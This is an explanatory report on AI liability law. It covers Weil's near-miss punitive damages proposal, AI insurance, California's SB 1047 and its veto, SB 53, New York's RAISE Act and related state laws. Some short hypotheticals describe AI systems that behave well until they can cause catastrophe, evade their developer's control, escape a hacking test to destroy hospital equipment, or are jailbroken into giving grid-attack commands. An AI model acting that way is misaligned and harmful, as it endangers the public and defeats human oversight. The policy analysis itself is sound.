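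| Chance of a compensable accident | Award needed to charge for the full risk | Expected payment if the award is always $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $10,000 |

If near misses are rare, the award needed becomes as hard to collect as the damages for the catastrophe itself. Weil acknowledges that the scheme works badly where developers do not expect near misses. A capable system might behave well until it could do enormous damage, so no smaller lawsuit would come first. Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The elasticity terms are meant to discourage this, but they have no effect if there is never an accident to sue over.

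Courts would also have to abandon settled rules. They award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence, and judges could not easily relax that requirement for AI alone. Weil admits in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the paper, that no precedent bases punitive damages on harm that never occurred. The US Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the compensatory damages.

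Weil replies that punitive damages exist mainly to deter conduct that ordinary damages would not deter enough, and that this purpose does not depend on malice. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, but courts did not follow it. Weil does not expect judges to accept it now and looks to legislatures instead. A statute would also warn companies in advance, which might satisfy the constitutional concern about fair notice.

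N is the hardest number to find. Weil suggests testing whether a system could cause a catastrophe by each known route, estimating how likely it would be to take that route, and adding up the expected harm. Experts for each side would then argue over the result before a jury. Weil accepts that juries would make mistakes but thinks rough estimates would still give developers the right incentive, as long as they were not consistently too high or too low. Regulators also have to estimate the risk, and they have to do it before anything has gone wrong.

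A jury knows more after an accident, but under Weil's rules it can use that knowledge only to work out what the developer should have realised beforehand. It may not conclude that a catastrophe was more likely simply because a smaller accident happened. The award is also very sensitive to the estimated risk. Changing the risk in the worked example from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would raise the award from $10 billion to $100 billion, and experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk by much more than a factor of ten. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula, based on a checklist of warning signs, to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil found Hanson's version arbitrary but would welcome a simpler formula in a statute if researchers could devise a good one.

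### Insurance and the nuclear model

The threat of damages will not deter a developer that does not believe the risks are real. Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance, a rule that only a legislature could create. The required amount would rise with a system's dangerous capabilities, as predicted by the developer before training and as found in tests before deployment. A company that could neither get affordable insurance nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not go ahead.

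The largest available policies covered about $10 billion when Weil spoke to AXRP in 2024. At $10 million per life, that is enough to compensate for about 1,000 deaths. The paper had assumed that insurance might cover up to $1 trillion. Weil suggested that courts start from a low limit and raise it for any developer that could buy more coverage. A company with a $100 billion policy would then owe near-miss damages only for the risk of harm above that amount.

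In a 2024 workshop paper, Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, used nuclear power as a model to argue that frontier developers should have strict, limited and exclusive liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The limit would keep liability within what insurers can cover. Exclusive liability means that only the developer pays, not its suppliers or customers, so victims know whom to sue and only one company has to buy insurance.

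The American version of this arrangement dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires two main layers of insurance. Since 2024, the operator of a large nuclear plant has had to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the layers provide more than $15 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

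Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI because it caps liability. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the public can reasonably bear the small risk that remains. Nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, which would give them a reason to find out. A cap weakens that incentive most for companies worth far more than the cap. A developer worth $5 billion could not pay more than that anyway, but a $15 billion cap would greatly reduce what a developer worth $500 billion could lose.

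A liability cap also leaves the public to bear any losses above it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, observes that governments have agreed to cover some losses from vaccines and nuclear energy partly because both benefit the public, and questions whether they should do the same for private AI risks. An AI disaster could also cross borders, and victims in countries with weaker courts and insurance markets might have to rely on whatever their own governments could arrange.

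### Whether insurance would make developers safer

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that has passed the cost to someone else has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by leaving customers to pay part of any loss, charging more for risky conduct, inspecting businesses and refusing cover to companies that ignore safety rules. They sometimes fail. Some underprice risks to win customers, and others encourage clients to meet formal requirements without reducing risk, or to hide information.

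In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to identify when the benefits of insurance outweigh the moral hazard. Insurance can help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. When a product hurts its own users, the maker already has a strong reason to fix it, because it will otherwise lose customers. Outsiders cannot punish the maker this way, and executives tend to neglect disasters they have never experienced.

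For frontier AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer that covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks only. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, which would give all of them a reason to demand better safety. Trout would ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because they leave the risk with that company. Trout also advises against a broad requirement for shallow cover, which companies could satisfy without anyone examining their worst risks.

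Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless governments require one. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance but did not fund the study.

The insurance market has so far moved in a different direction. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The start-up Armilla began offering cover for chatbot errors through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Tran explains that insurers find this kind of risk easier to cover because they can identify the victims and measure the losses.

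Large developers had much less insurance than a catastrophe would require. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is 3% of the $10 billion that Weil thought the market could provide. Companies may be able to buy more if the law requires it, but an insurer cannot charge a careless developer more for a risk that its policy excludes.

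### Liability or regulation

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues saw tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments introduced proper regulation. Weil wanted tort law to play the central role. A regulator has to know which precautions work, and Weil does not believe that Congress or a new agency would know better than the companies. Mandatory rules can spread established safety practices, but they do little to make a company invent new ones. Weil would accept useful rules alongside liability if the law expressly preserved the right to sue.

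An economic model by Chen et al. supports part of each position. Making a company pay more than the harm it caused in an ordinary accident, much as Weil proposes, can improve public welfare even if it slows research. But where developers can direct research specifically at preventing extreme harm, liability cannot achieve the best result, and limits on the risk itself can do better. Ramakrishnan also concludes that tort liability alone is inadequate, partly because fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own systems. Ramakrishnan wants government agencies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

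Weil concedes that liability leaves several gaps. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and a government that took over an AI company could refuse to let anyone sue it. A private firm may be unable to stop a hostile state from stealing its model, however much it would owe afterwards. Other harms have no proper defendant. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous system in response, no court would make Meta pay for the result. Weil thinks this may justify regulating open-weight releases directly.

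Most of Weil's programme would need new legislation, but American legislatures have often made it harder to sue and, in Weil's account, almost never easier. By April 2024 Weil was discussing parts of the proposal with state legislators, many of whom were reluctant to oppose the technology industry.

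## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

On 7 February 2024, Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes and allowed the state's Attorney General to sue those that did not. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The bill adopted the familiar standard of reasonable care and gave a public official the power to enforce it. It contained little of Weil's programme, with no strict liability, no compulsory insurance and no damages for catastrophes that had not happened.

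### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation.

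The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024) that developers had trained the most advanced models then available with about a tenth of that computing power. The bill therefore targeted the next generation.

Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
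- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

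The bill did not define mass casualties. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It covered other harm only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model caused or "materially enabled" it. Theளphrase "materially enabled" brought in misuse by third parties. The scientists had left open whether developers would be liable for such misuse.

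### What developers had to do

The bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how the tests accounted for possible later changes to the model, and what would trigger a shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol.

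The bill would have required the developer to assess, before releasing the model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable. Traceability would have helped victims who might otherwise never learn that an AI system was involved.

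From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement about the remaining risks. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Such incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required companies that run very large computing clusters to identify customers who could be training covered models.

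The developer's most demanding duty was not to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified copy of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Unlike most of the other duties, this one depended on the risk itself rather than on how carefully the developer behaved. A developer that tested diligently, found a serious danger and released the model anyway would have violated it.

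A court would still have needed to decide which risks were unreasonable, probably by weighing costs and benefits much as the Hand formula does. But for covered models, the bill would have required the court to examine the decision to release the model. Weil fears that courts will not examine that decision in negligence cases, while Ramakrishnan thinks they can.

The ban would also have applied to a company's internal use of a model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. An accident during a test would have fallen under the earlier duties instead, such as protecting the model against unauthorised access.

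### Who could sue, and for how much

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these safety duties. Injured people could not sue under the bill, although employees could ask a court to stop retaliation against whistleblowers.

| Remedy | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | A violation from 2026 onward that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, 30% for a later one |
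| Injunction | Any violation, subject to the usual rules for injunctions | None stated |
| Damages | Any violation | None stated |
| Punitive damages | Clear and convincing proof of oppression, fraud or malice, as in existing law | None stated |

The maximum penalty would have risen with the cost of training the model, but not with the harm it caused. For the cheapest covered model, it would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power, it would have been $100 million and then $300 million.

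The Attorney General could have sought a penalty for any property damage caused by a violation, even if it fell short of a critical harm. The $500 million threshold determined which risks a developer had to guard against, and had no direct effect on when the developer could be penalised.

The purpose of the damages is less clear. The June version of the bill offered damages "to persons aggrieved", but the final version referred only to "monetary damages" and did not specify who would receive them, although it sent civil penalties to a state law-enforcement fund. Victims therefore could not have counted on the Attorney General's lawsuit to compensate them.

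A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how both compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. Comparing developers would have put pressure on any that fell behind, but it would have helped a defendant if the whole industry was careless.

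The bill also blocked two ways of avoiding liability. A developer could not use its terms of service to pass its liability to customers, a practice the AI Now Institute had warned about. And if a group of companies had deliberately and unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability, a court could hold the whole group liable. This addressed one form of the judgment-proof problem, in which a rich company puts a dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets. It did not address harms that exceeded the assets of the whole group.

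### What would have changed for victims

California already makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). SB 1047 expressly preserved existing duties and remedies, so victims could still have sued for negligence.

The bill would have made claimants' cases easier to prove. A claimant's lawyer could have started with the developer's published protocol and audit report, then asked for the test records that the bill would have required developers to keep. If the developer had violated one of the bill's duties, the claimant could have offered the violation as evidence of negligence, as claimants do with other safety statutes.

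An early version of the bill, from March, came closer to encouraging private lawsuits. It would have required a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to propose jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a covered model's dangerous capabilities. The final bill dropped the instructions, but its factors for judging reasonable care closely resemble a list the Division was to use in drafting them.

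The bill's main addition to existing law would have been to let the Attorney General go to court over a dangerous release before it happened. It would not have relaxed the rules on causation or compensated purely financial losses that negligence law leaves uncovered.

### A $600 million attack on the power grid

Suppose a developer trains a covered model with $200 million of computing power and offers it through an online service in 2026. An attacker gets past the model's safeguards and obtains exact commands for disabling a Californian grid operator's control systems. The attack destroys $600 million of equipment, and factories without power lose another $200 million in income.

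This would count as a critical harm because the model gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and the damage exceeded $500 million. It might not count if the model had only explained in general terms how power grids work, or if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same commands online.

The Attorney General would have to prove a violation, not just harm, to hold the developer liable. Suppose the developer's own tests had shown that a simple trick made the model plan such attacks, its protocol required a fix, and managers launched without one. The Attorney General could then argue that the developer had failed to follow its protocol, failed to take reasonable care over safeguards, and released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But if the developer had tested thoroughly and matched its best competitors, and someone had bypassed its safeguards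 with a method nobody had seen before, it would probably have owed nothing.

The developer would also argue that the attacker caused the damage. The bill gave this argument some support. Its definition of critical harm included harm that a model "materially enabled", but the penalty clause applied only to a violation that "causes" harm or creates an imminent threat. The Attorney General would answer that the attack was foreseeable and was what the safeguards were meant to prevent.

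If the Attorney General won, the penalty would be at most $20 million for a first violation, about 3% of the damage to the grid, and at most $60 million for a later one. The bill left unclear whether several failures in one release counted as several violations. The developer would face a larger threat from damages, perhaps including punitive damages if managers had knowingly ignored the test results.

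| Claimant | Legal basis | What it could seek from the careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | SB 1047 | Up to $20 million for a first violation, an injunction, and damages of uncertain scope |
| Grid operator | Negligence | $600 million for its equipment |
| Factories that lost only income | Negligence | Probably nothing |

If the damage to the grid had been $400 million, the developer's position would have been much the same. The Attorney General could still have sought a penalty for the careless release, because there had been a risk of a larger attack and the violation had damaged property.

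The bill could have made the most difference before the attack. If an employee had reported the test results a week before the launch, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop it.

### How the bill changed during 2024

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. The biggest changes were to how sure a developer had to be that its model was safe and when the state could demand money.

| | March | June | Final bill |
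|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety standard | Reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" against unreasonable risk |
| Civil penalty without harm or imminent threat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Basis of the penalty | Development cost, excluding labour | The same | Cost of computing power for training |
| Proof of compliance | Certificate under penalty of perjury | The same | Signed statement |
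| Outside audits | Optional | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The March version required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer cannot test a model that does not exist. The Assembly privacy committee accepted the point in June and removed the exemption for models that developers had certified as safe, so all developers of covered models would have to follow the safety rules.

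In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Nathan Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that developers could not foresee every harm because models can behave unexpectedly, and that reasonable care was the most common standard in existing tort law.

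To give reasonable assurance, a developer needs grounds for believing that its precautions will keep the risk acceptable, whereas reasonable care requires it to have behaved as a reasonable developer would. A company that did not know whether its model was safe would have struggled to meet the first standard, but might have met the second if nobody else knew how to find out. The amendment therefore moved the bill away from the scientists' wish to make developers prove safety, though the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk partly made up for this.

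The August amendments also ended civil penalties for violations that had caused neither harm nor an imminent threat, so a company could no longer be fined merely for skipping an audit. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred, but Calvin noted that California courts grant one only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Wiener also removed explicit references to court-ordered shutdown and deletion of models.

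Some of the August amendments made the bill stricter for developers. They brought the audits forward by two years and extended the release ban to internal use, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page that collects successive versions of the bill. The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its main remaining tasks to an existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board.

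### Supporters and opponents

Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who all co-wrote the scientists' request, supported the bill, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. In a joint letter with the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, they called it the minimum needed for effective regulation. The Assembly privacy committee took a similar view, noting that the required risk assessments resembled procedures the companies already claimed to follow.

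OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate these risks, and that a state law could drive talent out of California. Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models, opposed the bill, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and several other Californian Democrats in Congress also opposed it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research.

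Liability was one of the industry's main complaints. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, said developers would face lawsuits "for failing to foresee and block any harmful use of their models". It wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. The coalition overstated the duty, since the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to stop every misuse. The coalition's alternative would also have left most victims of a catastrophe without compensation, because few attackers could pay $500 million in damages.

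Critics also disagreed about how the bill would affect models built on existing ones. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill favoured such models and would entrench the largest developers. Open-source developers worried that it would discourage companies from publishing models for others to build on.

In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener made substantial amendments. It wanted the state to do much less enforcement before any harm occurred and to concentrate on holding companies responsible for catastrophes that happened, with the quality of a company's safety plan affecting its liability. Wiener told TechCrunch that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the revised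 bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain.

The trade associations still objected to "untenable liability risks" in a coalition letter of 23 August, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024).

### Open-weight models and the threat of prison

The final text limited the shutdown duty to training and to models and modified copies that the developer controlled. It did not require developers to build a permanent kill switch into models that anyone could download, as critics warned it would. The June amendments had already excluded copies outside the developer's control, partly in response to this complaint.

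The complaint about liability for modified copies was better founded. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described developers as liable for harm from models they directly control, but the bill went further. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would have had to consider how others might modify it, and could not have published them if the risk was unreasonable. The developer was meant to stay responsible until someone else fine-tuned the model enough to become the developer of a new covered model.

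Under the bill, someone could fine-tune a covered model with nearly a third of the minimum training compute for such a model without taking over responsibility for it. The Assembly committee doubted that anyone could guarantee safety up to that point. OpenAI had found that 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), could begin to change a model's behaviour. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, the company had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

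Wiener's August amendments reduced this problem but did not remove it. A developer would not be responsible for harm from a modified copy if its own model had not materially contributed to that harm, for example because the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The final definition of a modified copy also appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excluded the cheap modifications that caused the most concern.

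The claim that developers could go to prison had some basis in earlier versions of the bill. Until August, the bill required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so an officer who knowingly lied could have been prosecuted. An honest mistake about a model's safety or a failure to prevent an attack would not have been perjury. The final bill replaced the certificate with an ordinary signed statement and created no new crime, although existing laws against giving false documents to public agencies would still have applied.

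### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly approved it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, as recorded in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Fortune (2024) initially reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 9.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before the deadline. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to which models the bill covered. It applied only to the largest and most expensive ones, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on evidence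 about what AI systems could do and flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

The bill did have the gap described in the first objection. From 2027, the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train would still have been exempt. The cost threshold was meant to spare start-ups and universities, so closing the gap would have required regulating some of the developers whom other critics wanted to protect.

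Newsom's objection about high-risk settings is weaker for catastrophic misuse. An attacker can ask an ordinary chatbot for help with a cyberattack, so where a company deploys a model is a poor indicator of that danger. Newsom also complained that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill's duties did cover the whole model, but they concerned only the risk of critical harm.

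Newsom did not cite liability as a reason for the veto. His message did not discuss the Attorney General's lawsuits, the penalties or the standard of reasonable care, and did not repeat the industry's complaints about open-weight models. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also accepted that the state might need to act alone if Congress did nothing.

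The legislature did not override the veto. An override would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received. Newsom convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's follow-up bill.

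## What the states enacted instead, 2025–2026

Newsom signed SB 53, a replacement for SB 1047 also written by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. It drops the main demands of SB 1047, so it does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model or make anyone pay damages for a catastrophe. New York enacted nearly the same rules in its RAISE Act, and in July 2026 Illinois passed a similar law that added yearly audits.

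### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took this form in July 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener's office announced amendments based on the advice of Newsom's working group (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

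A large developer's safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, must address catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
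- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 1047 had also covered attacks on critical infrastructure by people following a model's precise instructions. SB 53 would generally not cover such an attack, however much damage it did, because a person carried it out.

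The plan must explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the dangers of using its models internally. The developer must review the plan every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. With each new model it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use.

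Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with a weak plan can comply by describing it accurately and following it.

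### Penalties for breaking the plan

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only if a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a banned false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own plan. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it. Smaller frontier developers have some duties under the law but face no civil penalty for ignoring them.

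A developer can therefore owe a penalty even if nobody was hurt, and can owe nothing after a disaster. In the earlier example of the power grid attack, where managers skipped a fix that their own protocol required, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation, plus damages. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million from the developer for violating its published plan, if the plan required the fix. If the plan did not mention the fix, launching without it might not have been a violation.

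An analysis by the California Legislature lists late changes that weakened the law. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm, and excused false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The scientists had wanted developers to be liable if their safety claims later proved false, so the last change moved the law further from their request. An earlier version had also required annual outside audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

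In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had violated the law when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires little more than a voluntary plan and honesty about it.

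### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have banned the release of frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amended version, which Hochul signed in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

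The amendment replaced most of the text with California's. It removed the release ban, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The New York State Senate's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and its definition of catastrophic risk.

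New York kept some stricter rules. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and must describe "in detail" how they handle the risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules and charge large developers for its costs. A developer that fails to register with the office can owe $1,000 a day. But as in California, only the Attorney General can seek the main penalties, and the law states that it creates no private right of action.

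Illinois went further by requiring large developers to pay an independent auditor to examine their compliance every year, under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit and safety-plan duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York had dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

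OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. The trade group TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The auditors' task is narrower than that suggests, because they check each company against its own plan. The audits make it easier to discover when a company hasn't followed its plan, but they don't require any company to commit to more.

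### How a safety plan could help a victim

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve people's rights under existing law, so victims can still sue for negligence, and the published plans could help them. Suppose a developer's plan says it will not test AI agents for hacking ability on any machine connected to the internet, but its staff do so anyway, and an agent escapes and destroys a hospital's scanners. The hospital could use the plan to support its negligence claim.

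The plan would help the hospital show that the developer had foreseen this kind of accident. It would also show that the developer knew of a suitable precaution and considered it practical, so it would be hard for the developer to argue under the Hand formula that the precaution was too burdensome. The hospital would still have to prove causation.

If the developer broke its plan, it would also violate SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own plans. California courts apply a rebuttable presumption of negligence when a defendant violates a statute and thereby causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The developer would reply that SB 53 exists to inform the public and the government, not to set rules of conduct for lawsuits. The hospital could point to the law's preamble, which says that safety will depend partly on developers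 "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. It is uncertain which argument would win.

Without the presumption, the plan would still be useful evidence. American courts generally let claimants show that a company ignored its own safety rules, but do not treat those rules as the legal standard of care. Doing so would make a company easier to sue for promising more than its competitors.

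SB 53 creates some of that problem anyway, because a vague plan is harder to break than a detailed one. Publishing the plans partly offsets this. If four large developers promise to isolate their hacking tests and a fifth does not, a claimant can use the four plans to argue that the fifth fell below the industry standard. The preamble also calls such plans "an industry best practice", which would make it awkward for a developer to dismiss them as publicity.

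The published documents may omit the most useful details, because developers can redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. But California and New York require developers to keep the redacted material for five years, so a court could order a developer to produce it. The developer could also use these records to defend itself by showing that it tested carefully and followed a plan as good as other developers'.

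### Two California laws that affect lawsuits directly

Newsom signed two narrower laws in October 2025 that apply to private claims. One of them, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously.

AB 316 does not make developers strictly liable. A defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. The developer of the agent that shuts down a payment system after finding an unknown flaw cannot escape liability by saying that the agent made its own decision. But it can still say that no reasonable company would have anticipated the agent's behaviour, which may amount to much the same defence. The scientists' clause on unpredictable systems would have weakened that argument too, but AB 316 leaves it to the courts.

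SB 243 creates a right to sue, but only over companion chatbots, which are systems designed to meet a user's social needs. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. They have extra duties towards users they know to be children, such as reminding them to take breaks. Anyone injured by a violation can claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

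| Law | Who can sue | Trigger | Maximum sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney General | Breaking the disclosure or reporting rules, or the developer's own plan | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney General, for the main penalties | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| AB 316 (California) | Anyone with a claim under existing law | Harm for which existing law already makes the defendant liable | None of its own |
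| SB 243 (California) | Anyone injured by a violation | Breaking the companion chatbot rules | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |

California's legislature let victims enforce an AI safety law in SB 243, where the harm was familiar and the victims were users, but it gave victims of a catastrophe no such right in SB 53.

### Legal protection in exchange for safety measures

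Other bills would have reduced liability for developers that took certain safety measures. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out the case for such safe harbours. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to hide its problems. If it receives immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure, it can be open about its problems, and others can help prevent accidents.

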